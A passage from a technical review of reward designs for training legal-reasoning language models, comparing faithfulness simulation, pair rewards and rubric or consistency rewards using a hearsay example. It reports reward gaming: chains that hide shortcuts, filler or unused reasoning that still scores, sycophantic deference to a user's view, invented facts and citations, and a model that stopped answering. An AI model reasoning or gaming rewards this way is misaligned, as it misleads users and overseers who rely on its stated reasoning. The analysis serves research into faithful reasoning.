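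| How the model really decides | What its chain says | Simulator's prediction | Model's answer | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by the hearsay rule | the hearsay rule | hearsay | hearsay | 1 |
| by the shortcut | the hearsay rule | hearsay | not hearsay | 0 |
| by the shortcut | "A fall after a complaint means not hearsay." | not hearsay | not hearsay | 1 |

The method penalizes reasoning that hides a shortcut behind a respectable argument, but it fully rewards reasoning that states the shortcut openly. Hase and Potts intend this because they want the reasoning to show what the model relies on, whether or not the model should rely on it.

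A capable simulator might predict the answer from its own knowledge without using the chain. To control for this, the simulator also makes a prediction from the question and answer without the chain. Training gives more weight to examples where the chain corrected or misled the simulator. When another model writes the altered questions, Hase and Potts also keep only those that the model and the simulator would answer differently.

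The training differs from GRPO. If a chain fails, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the good chain r⁺ more probable and the failed one r⁻ less probable by minimizing

$$L = -R\log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - 0.4\,R\log\left(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\right)$$

where R is the weight of the example and ε is a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite.

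Hase and Potts tested two kinds of alteration. In the first, the original question includes a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors one answer, and the altered question leaves it out. The chain then has to reveal whether the cue changed the answer. Their measure, called G-mean, is

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. Training raised G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. One set contained legal questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, 640 for training and 320 for testing, each reduced to two options. On a set of logic questions, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

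In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat her husband's donut and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agrees with her and gives only moral reasons. After training, it argues that the act was unacceptable, says it will adjust its response to her view, and then agrees with her. If a legal model deferred to a supervising lawyer's opinion in this way, its reasoning would at least alert the reader to the deference.

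The second kind of alteration is closer to paired cases. Another model writes a related question, such as one that asks about a different entity or reverses "most" to "least". The main reported gain was only about 2 points of simulator accuracy. On the legal questions, predictions made without the chains improved as well, so the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its chains becoming more informative. The legal evidence therefore supports this training as a way to expose undue influence on a model, but it doesn't show that lawyers could better predict from a chain how the model would treat a case with different facts.

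A likely reason for the gap is that admitting to a cue takes one sentence. The model's rewrites succeeded nearly every time on cues, but at most 70–80% of the time on the other questions. Improvement on one kind of question did not carry over to the other. It also did not extend to cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect, where G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that favored an answer.

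Simulation training does not directly make an answer depend on its chain of thought. A model could choose its answer before writing anything and then report its reasons accurately, and the simulator would predict its answers just as well. An accurate report may be enough for the applicant, since she can learn from it which fact to correct. Hase and Potts did not also train for correct answers, and accuracy typically changed by one or two points.

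### Rewarding only pairs of right answers

A chain of reasoning can determine the model's answer and let a reader predict its next one while stating a false rule. Testing with paired cases exposes many such rules, and a trainer could also use the pairs in the reward. For example, the two versions of the wet-floor case differ only in the lawyer's purpose. The model would earn 1 if it answered "not hearsay" to the first and "hearsay" to the second, and 0 otherwise. The table compares this reward with an ordinary one averaged over the two cases, assuming that the model answers each version independently.

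| Strategy | Right on version 1 | Right on version 2 | Single-case reward | Pair reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: a fall and a complaint mean "not hearsay" | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always "hearsay" | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Random guess | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Hearsay rule, applied with 60% accuracy | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Hearsay rule, applied with 90% accuracy | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 |

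The shortcut ignores the decisive fact, so it earns half of the single-case reward and none of the pair reward. Part of the benefit comes from balanced training data, because an even mix of the two versions favors the rule even when the reward scores each case alone. Training on one-failure cases helped the welfare-benefit networks in a similar way.

The pair reward adds a shift in emphasis. Let P₁ and P₂ be the model's accuracy on the two versions. The expected pair reward is P₁P₂, and its gradient is

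$$\nabla(P_1 P_2) = P_2\,\nabla P_1 + P_1\,\nabla P_2$$

If the model is right every time on version 1 and 10% of the time on version 2, an improvement on version 2 counts ten times as much as the same improvement on version 1. A single-case reward counts them equally.

The shortcut can still earn some reward while the model is learning. Suppose a model uses the shortcut half the time and the 60%-accurate rule half the time, so that its chance of being right is 0.8 on version 1 (P₁) and 0.3 on version 2 (P₂). A shortcut answer to version 1 is always right, and it earns the pair reward whenever the model also gets version 2 right. Averaged over both versions, the shortcut earns 0.15 and the rule 0.33. The rule therefore earns more than twice as much as the shortcut, whereas with single-case rewards it leads by only 0.60 to 0.50.

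This is hard to use in GRPO because the score belongs to a pair, while GRPO needs a reward for each response. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026), on spatial reasoning, says that converting one into the other is the main challenge of its method. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) explains that GRPO also standardizes rewards separately for each question, so it never compares the two sides of a pair.

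Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency*, use the reward closest to the pair reward. They trained models to answer questions about images and videos. Mirroring an image can change the correct answer from "left" to "right", so the original and mirrored versions form a pair. Each correct response earns the usual reward, plus a bonus of up to 0.3 that increases with the number of correct responses to the other version.

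In the algorithm as printed, though, the bonus nearly cancels out. If half of the responses to the mirrored image are right, every right response to the original earns 1.15 instead of 1, and every wrong one still earns 0. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which is also 1.15 times as large, so the advantages are the same as without the bonus. The bonus can matter only by increasing the weight of correctness relative to the format reward.

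It is unclear how much the bonus contributed. The share of pairs with both answers right was 24.1% before training, 28.8% after GRPO on the original questions, 35.3% after training on both versions without the bonus, and 45.7% with the full method. But the full method also keeps searching for transformations that the model finds difficult, and versions that kept the bonus but simplified this search scored between 35.7% and 41.5%. The safest conclusion is that training on both versions helps, although it took twice as much computing time as training on the originals.

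Liu and colleagues also tested a bonus for answers that fit together even when both were wrong. With this bonus, 42.7% of pairs had two wrong answers that fit together, compared with 30.2% under the full method. In the wet-floor case, the bonus would reward a model that got both versions backwards.

To keep the pair reward from canceling, a trainer could pair each response to version 1 with a response to version 2, score each pair 1 if both responses are right and 0 otherwise, and standardize the scores across pairs. Both responses would receive their pair's advantage. This would add noise, since a right response would score 0 whenever its partner was wrong.

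*Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (2026) uses a simpler method for voice assistants, which should act when their own user speaks but stay silent when someone else says the same words. It puts responses to both versions into one GRPO group and scores each response on its own. If a model always acts, its responses are all right when its user speaks and all wrong when someone else does. Separate groups would then give every response an advantage of zero, while the joint group penalizes the wrong ones. The study doesn't compare the joint group with separate groups, so it can't show that the joint group improved the results. By the earlier derivation, adding the same amount to every reward for one question doesn't change the average update, so any benefit would have to come from the size and timing of the updates.

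Pair rewards are also a poor starting point for weak models. If a model gets 20% of each version right, only 4% of its pairs succeed, and a group of eight pairs has a 28% chance of containing at least one success. With single-case rewards, a group of eight answers to either version has an 83% chance. A trainer could begin with single-case rewards and add the pair reward as accuracy improves.

No published study appears to have used a pair reward on legal questions, so the wet-floor calculation is only an illustration. *TypedCSIP* (2026) does train a classifier on legal pairs, to identify conflicts between pieces of Chinese legislation. Experts made the smallest revision that would resolve each conflict, and the training contrasted the revised text with the original. This changes how the classifier represents legal texts, but it involves no reward or written reasoning.

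A third version of the case, with the decisive fact missing, would make the test stricter. *DeFacto* (2025) removes the relevant part of a picture, then rewards the model for answering "Unknown" and penalizes it for guessing. The penalty is larger if the guess is right, because a right answer without the evidence suggests that the model used something else. In the wet-floor case, the trainer would leave out every clue to the lawyer's purpose. A model that still answered "not hearsay" would receive the larger penalty if that was the right answer in the full case.

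All of these pair rewards score only the answers, so a chain of reasoning that doesn't affect the answer can still earn the full reward. A trainer who also wants the chain to drive the answer would have to add a term such as CIR. The trainer could apply that term only to pairs the model gets right, so that a chain built on a false rule earns nothing for influencing the answer.

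## Rewarding the form and legal content of the reasoning

A score such as CIR favors reasoning that influences the answer, and a pair reward favors answers that change with the decisive fact, but neither checks the law stated in the reasoning. The other common remedy is to grade the text of the reasoning. Some designs check only that the expected parts of a legal argument are present. Others check that the statute, charge and sentence are consistent with one another, or use a second model to assess the law.

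The earlier derivation shows what to expect from any such grade. Let g(q,t) be the grade for chain t and w its weight in the reward. The expected reward becomes

$$J(q) = \sum_t p(t \mid q)\,\big[V(q,t) + w\,g(q,t)\big]$$

If the answer doesn't depend on the chain, V is the same for every chain and drops out of the chain term as before. What remains is

$$w \sum_t g(q,t)\,\nabla p(t \mid q)$$

This is zero only if every chain gets the same grade, so training now improves the text even when the answer doesn't depend on it. But two models that write the same words get the same grade, even if only one uses them to reach its answer. The grade may still help indirectly, because once a model often writes out the rule, its answers may begin to depend on it, and the reward for right answers can then strengthen that dependence. The grade doesn't guarantee this, so the question for each design below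 is whether a model could earn the full reward with a chain it never uses.

### Headings and premises

The simplest way to grade legal reasoning is to check that it has the parts of a legal answer. *Unlocking LLM Legal Reasoning with IRAC-Constrained Chain-of-Thought* describes IRAC-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained first to imitate a stronger model's reasoning in the four IRAC parts, then by reinforcement learning with a reward for that structure. Accuracy on Bar Exam QA, a set of questions for aspiring lawyers, rose from 47.9% for the original model to 58.1%. This gain combines the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning, and it doesn't show what a structural reward adds to a reward for right answers.

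A model can easily satisfy a check for four parts without reasoning. On the wet-floor question, it could write: "Issue: whether the remark is hearsay. Rule: the definition of hearsay applies. Application: we compare the facts with the definition. Conclusion: not hearsay." The same text would fit every hearsay question with only the conclusion changed.

*SyLeR* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for how closely each part of its reasoning matches a text outside that reasoning. The system retrieves one statute and up to three related cases for each legal question, and the model then writes a major premise (the law), a minor premise (the facts) and a conclusion. The reward depends on how similar the major premise is to the retrieved law, the minor premise to the question, and the conclusion to the correct answer. A response in the wrong format gets 0. Before this reward training,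 the model learns to imitate syllogisms that GPT-4o wrote by working backwards from the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues report more accurate answers in both Chinese and French.

The prompt contains both the retrieved law and the question, so a model can score well on the two premises by copying them and then give an answer it reached some other way. Similarity is also an imprecise test of legal content, since "The lawyer offers the remark to show that the manager had a warning" and "The lawyer offers the remark to show that the floor was wet" share most of their words but lead to opposite results. If the system retrieves the wrong statute, the reward favors repeating it.

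### Links from the facts to the sentence

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, reward agreement between the steps of a criminal judgment. Their models read the facts of a Chinese case and write four steps, on the facts, the statute, the charge and the sentence. A separate answer block then states the predicted statute, charge and sentence. The reward is

$$R = 0.75\,R_{\text{legal}} + 0.0625\,R_{\text{structure}} + 0.1875\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

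R_legal covers the accuracy of the three predictions and the format of the response. R_structure gives credit for each step that is present, and more credit for a longer step, up to a cap. R_consistency is the average of three scores:

- **Facts to statute**: the probability that a simple classifier assigns to the predicted statutes, given the words in the facts.
- **Statute to charge**: the strength of the link in a table built from the training cases, with 2 for a statute that directly governs the charge, 1 for an indirect link and 0 for none, divided by the maximum.
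- **Charge to sentence**: how near the predicted sentence is to the most typical one for that charge.

The program computes these scores from the statutes, charges and sentence in the answer block, not from the reasoning. They measure whether the parts of the answer fit the facts and each other. Only the format and structure rewards depend on the four steps, and they measure presence and length. A model that predicted the right outcome could therefore put filler under the four headings and still earn the full reward. A penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model would discourage filler, but it wouldn't make the answer depend on the steps.

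One of the sample responses that Kang and colleagues print shows that the reward does not penalize invented facts in the reasoning unless they make the answer worse. In the case, a man pushed a neighbor, and the neighbor broke his leg. The response lowers the sentence on the grounds that the man surrendered and confessed, although neither is in the printed facts. It still names the right statute and charge, includes all four steps, and predicts a sentence of 10 months, when the court gave 12.

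The link from facts to statute has a further weakness. The classifier is Naive Bayes. For each statute s, it multiplies how common the statute is by how often each feature w of the wording appears in cases under that statute:

$$\text{score}(s) = p(s) \times p(w_1 \mid s) \times p(w_2 \mid s) \times \cdots$$

Dividing each statute's score by the total score of all the statutes gives its probability. The classifier counts each feature separately, so it ignores how the features relate. It can therefore make the knife-and-phone mistake described earlier, taking "knife" and "phone" as signs of robbery when the defendant stole both. A legal reward should discourage this kind of shortcut.

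Suppose the classifier gives robbery a probability of 0.90 and theft 0.05 in a case where theft is correct. The classifier's score has a weight of 0.0625 in the total, so it gives robbery an advantage of about 0.05. The accuracy reward should normally outweigh that. But if every response to a case names a wrong statute and the responses otherwise score alike, the classifier's score alone determines which response training favors.

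The score also discourages naming a second statute. It averages the probabilities of the predicted statutes, which can't add up to more than 1, so two correct statutes can score at most 0.5, while the more obvious one alone can score nearly 1. Omitting a secondary statute was the most common error remaining after training, at 27.5% of all errors, though the scoring rule may not be the cause.

Kang and colleagues first trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to imitate four-step explanations, using about 240,000 cases. They then applied reinforcement learning using 9,691 cases. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, they added the components one at a time and tested each version on about 20,000 cases.

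| Training | Statutes (F1) | Charges (F1) | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.391 |
| + outcome-only reinforcement learning | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.454 |
| + extra weight on uncertain tokens | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| + structure and consistency rewards | 0.919 | 0.908 | 0.501 |
| + token weights based on consistency | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.536 |

The structure and consistency rewards improved all three predictions more than outcome-only training did. They could have done this by teaching the model which statutes, charges and sentences usually go together, without changing the role of the reasoning. The last component changes how strongly training adjusts each token. For example, the weight of tokens in the step on statutes depends partly on the facts-to-statute score, regardless of their content.

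The reasoning did become better legal writing. GPT-5.2 judged 500 cases without being told about the four steps and gave the full method an average of 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.36 for outcome-only training. In a blind comparison on 800 cases, three legal experts also rated every step higher after the full method than after imitation alone.

Kang and colleagues go further and claim that the reasoning drives the prediction. Their evidence is a test in which legal collaborators changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases. The prediction changed in the legally expected direction in 83% of cases after the full training, 61% after imitation alone and 43% before any training. This is a good test of whether answers respond to the facts that matter. But because it edits the facts rather than the reasoning, a model that went straight from the facts to the answer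 could also pass. The test also did not include a model rewarded only for correct outcomes for comparison.

A variation on this experiment suggests that the example explanations, rather than the reward, made the difference. The larger model that wrote them had seen the judgments. When its instructions let it start from the answer, the fully trained student responded correctly to only 60% of the changed facts, compared with 83% when the larger model had to work forward from the facts. The reward was the same in both versions, so it didn't make up for poor examples.

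### Having a model judge the law

Someone who knows the law can reject a false rule even when the reasoning has all the right headings, and a second language model can do the same during training. For Unilaw-R1, the model for Chinese multiple-choice questions, Cai and colleagues combined the 1-or-0 reward for the answer with a separate reward for the legal quality of the reasoning. A competent judge model would mark down the claim that only written statements can be hearsay. But legally valid reasoning can still earn the full reward even if the model never uses it to choose its answer.

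A judge asked for one overall grade must also decide what matters in each case. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, give the judge a list of issues taken from the court's decision. Their dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 Korean civil and administrative cases. A language model turned each judgment into a tree of issues, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each. In a life insurance dispute, for example, the main issue is whether the insurer must pay, and one issue below it is whether the death had an external cause.

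A response can earn up to 10 points, including 5 for the right final order. If there are N issues below the top of the tree, it gets 2/N for each one it mentions and another 3/N if its conclusion on that issue matches the court's.

In the wet-floor question, these issues are whether the customer spoke outside court and whether the lawyer offers the remark to prove what it asserts. A valid argument would earn all 10 points. The false rule about written statements, given alone, would earn only the 5 for the right answer, since it addresses neither issue. But a model could write that the customer spoke outside court, that the lawyer isn't offering the remark for its truth, and that the remark is not hearsay because only written statements can be. The judge is told to check whether the response raises each issue and reaches the right conclusion on it, but not whether anything else in the response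 is false or whether the final order follows from the issues. This response could therefore earn 10 points too, and so could a valid argument that had no effect on the model's answer.

Lee and colleagues checked the rubrics with two groups of Korean lawyers, who marked about 300 issues in 44 responses. The groups agreed at 0.87 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT and Gemini models agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74. The models were more lenient, often accepting a legal concept that was only similar to the right one. The judge used in training was a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, which seems to have agreed with the lawyers at only about 0.40 in the published results. Gemini-2.0-Flash, one of the models at 0.74, scored the final tests.

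Lee and colleagues made a comparison that most of this work lacks. They trained Gemma-3-4B with GRPO twice, once with the full rubric and once with 10 points for the right final order and nothing for the issues. The average score on 300 test cases was 4.02 before training, 4.31 after outcome-only training and 4.77 after rubric training. The rubric-trained model also got more final orders right than the model trained only on final orders. This is more informative than its higher score, since a model trained on the rubric should do well on the rubric.

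A likely reason is that the rubric provides a signal when outcomes don't. If a model gets the final order right 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight responses contain no right order, and outcome-only GRPO learns nothing from them. The rubric still ranks those responses by the legal issues they cover. That signal could improve accuracy whether or not the final order depends on the written analysis. Each version was trained only once because of the cost, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

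Surprisingly, rubric training led the model to mention fewer of the court's issues, although each mention earns points. With seven issues, mentioning one and getting it wrong still earns about 0.29 points. Leaving it out helps the score only if mentioning it would lose more points elsewhere, for example by lowering the chance of the right final order by more than about six percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid subtle issues because a mistake on one can make the conclusions above it wrong. If so, the text was affecting what came after it, which would be weak evidence that the model was using the chain. But the model could have started writing more briefly or cautiously for other reasons, and a test that cut or corrupted the chain would give much better evidence.

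Lee and colleagues also found that responses with better issue scores had more correct final orders, and they took this to suggest a causal effect. The same correlation would appear if a model chose the final order first and then wrote conclusions on each issue to match.

Kang and colleagues also tested a method they call "Issue Tree Rubrics" but attribute to Cai and colleagues, so it isn't clear which of the two designs they used. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reached an F1 score of 0.896 for charges, compared with 0.869 for outcome-only training and 0.921 for Kang and colleagues' own method. Whichever design they used, grading legal content seems to make answers somewhat more accurate. None of these studies altered a trained model's chain of reasoning to test whether its answers had come to depend on it.

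### Citations, jargon and length

Sahoo and Shenk show what can happen when a reward measures only how legal a response looks. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, using the reward

$$r = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

The reward's three terms are based on the number of citations, legal terms and words in a response. Each term is how many standard deviations that number is above or below the original model's average, up to a limit of three. The reward has no term for a correct answer, or for giving an answer at all.

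On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% before training to 7.2% after. The model had mostly stopped giving answers in the required form. The share of responses in that form fell from 90.0% to 10.9% overall, and from 100% to 15% on the 20 hearsay questions. Of the roughly 35 answers still in that form, 65.7% were right, compared with 55.6% of such answers before training, but 35 answers are too few to show whether the model's legal ability changed.

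The main cause is probably the 256-token limit on responses. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, but the reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, which don't fit in 256 tokens. The average response grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, so many responses must have hit the limit before reaching the answer line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate this from a learned preference for not answering, and that a test with a higher limit would help.

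Their proof that never answering is the best strategy under such a reward shows only that it does strictly better than strategies that sometimes give short answers. A long response that ends with an answer earns at least as much as the same response without one, as long as there is room for both, because the extra words count towards its length. Without a limit on length, whether the model answers has almost no effect on the reward.

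The experiment clearly shows the risk of rewarding surface features, but it is not direct evidence about outcome-only training, because it gave no reward for correct answers. An outcome-only reward would give 0 to every response that reached the length limit before finishing, so training would favor the responses that finished. The other designs in this section also reward accuracy, and JPO caps its reward for length.

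Sahoo and Shenk recommend adding a reward for correctness, capping the reward for length below the token limit and asking for the answer first. The first two remedies are sensible, but the third would be a mistake if the reasoning is meant to drive the answer. These models write from left to right, so an answer on the first line can't depend on an argument that comes after it. Raising the token limit avoids the problem while still letting the reasoning come before the answer.

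Their citation check is relevant to any reward that counts legal authorities. A program found 12 case names in 84 responses from the trained model, and all 12 passed a format test. One name, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times. Only a search of a case database can show whether such a case exists. Comparing citations with those in the court's judgment would be too strict, since Lee and colleagues found at least 25 different Korean Supreme Court decisions that courts cite for the same rule.

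### When a false rule drives the right answer

Rewards for legal content have weaknesses, but unlike rewards for influence, they can penalize a chain that reaches the right answer through a false rule. When the false rule about written statements leads a model to the right answer in the first version of the wet-floor case, both Legal∆'s information gain and a reward based on CIR would favor the chain. A judge that compared the chain with Rule 801 would reject it.

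The table shows scores for four chains, each followed by the right answer in the first version of the case. The content score is 1 if the chain states and applies the right rule, and the influence score is 1 if the answer depends on the chain.

| Reasoning chain | Content | Influence | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right rule, and the answer depends on it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Right rule, but the answer ignores it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
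| False rule, and the answer depends on it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Generalities that the answer ignores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both the sum and the product favor a chain that is valid and drives the answer. But the sum rewards a false rule that drives the answer as much as a valid argument that doesn't, and it rewards both more than generalities. Under the sum, a model that rarely writes valid chains that drive its answers could spend much of its training learning to rely on false rules, which the product would not reward.

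The product can give valid reasoning too little reward on easy questions. A capable model may apply the two-part hearsay rule before it writes anything, so its valid chain has no influence and scores 0. If every response in a group is like this, the group gives GRPO no training signal about the law. Legal∆'s multiplier avoids this by still giving a right answer half of the correctness reward when the chain made no difference, and a trainer could treat the content score the same way. For a model that only drafts arguments, the content score alone would be enough, since the lawyer has already chosen the conclusion.

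A combined reward also depends on how accurately the judge assesses the legal content. Suppose a chain lists three requirements for hearsay: someone made the remark outside court, a party offers it for its truth, and the speaker stood to gain from it. Only the third is invented. A judge that checks for the two real requirements may pass this chain, and the model may then rely on the invented one. The model would still answer correctly in the first version of the case, but in the second the customer had nothing to gain, so it would wrongly answer "not hearsay".

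The hardest failure to catch is a shortcut that determines which argument the model makes. A model may see a fall and an earlier complaint and, from habit, write that the lawyer offers the remark to show a warning. It then states the hearsay rule correctly and reasons from that purpose to "not hearsay". In the first version of the case, the reasoning is valid, the answer depends on it and the answer is right, so the response earns the full combined reward. Cutting or corrupting the reasoning would only confirm that the model uses it, and would not reveal that the model stated the lawyer's purpose from habit.

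The second version of the case exposes this habit, because the lawyer now wants to prove that the floor was wet, but the model still argues about a warning. A grader that checks the reasoning against the facts will reject the argument, and the final answer will also be wrong. A combined reward therefore needs paired cases in the training set. No published legal experiment appears to have combined a grader, a comparison of verdicts and paired cases. The closest design, Capital One's message-screening model, used the first two but no paired cases.
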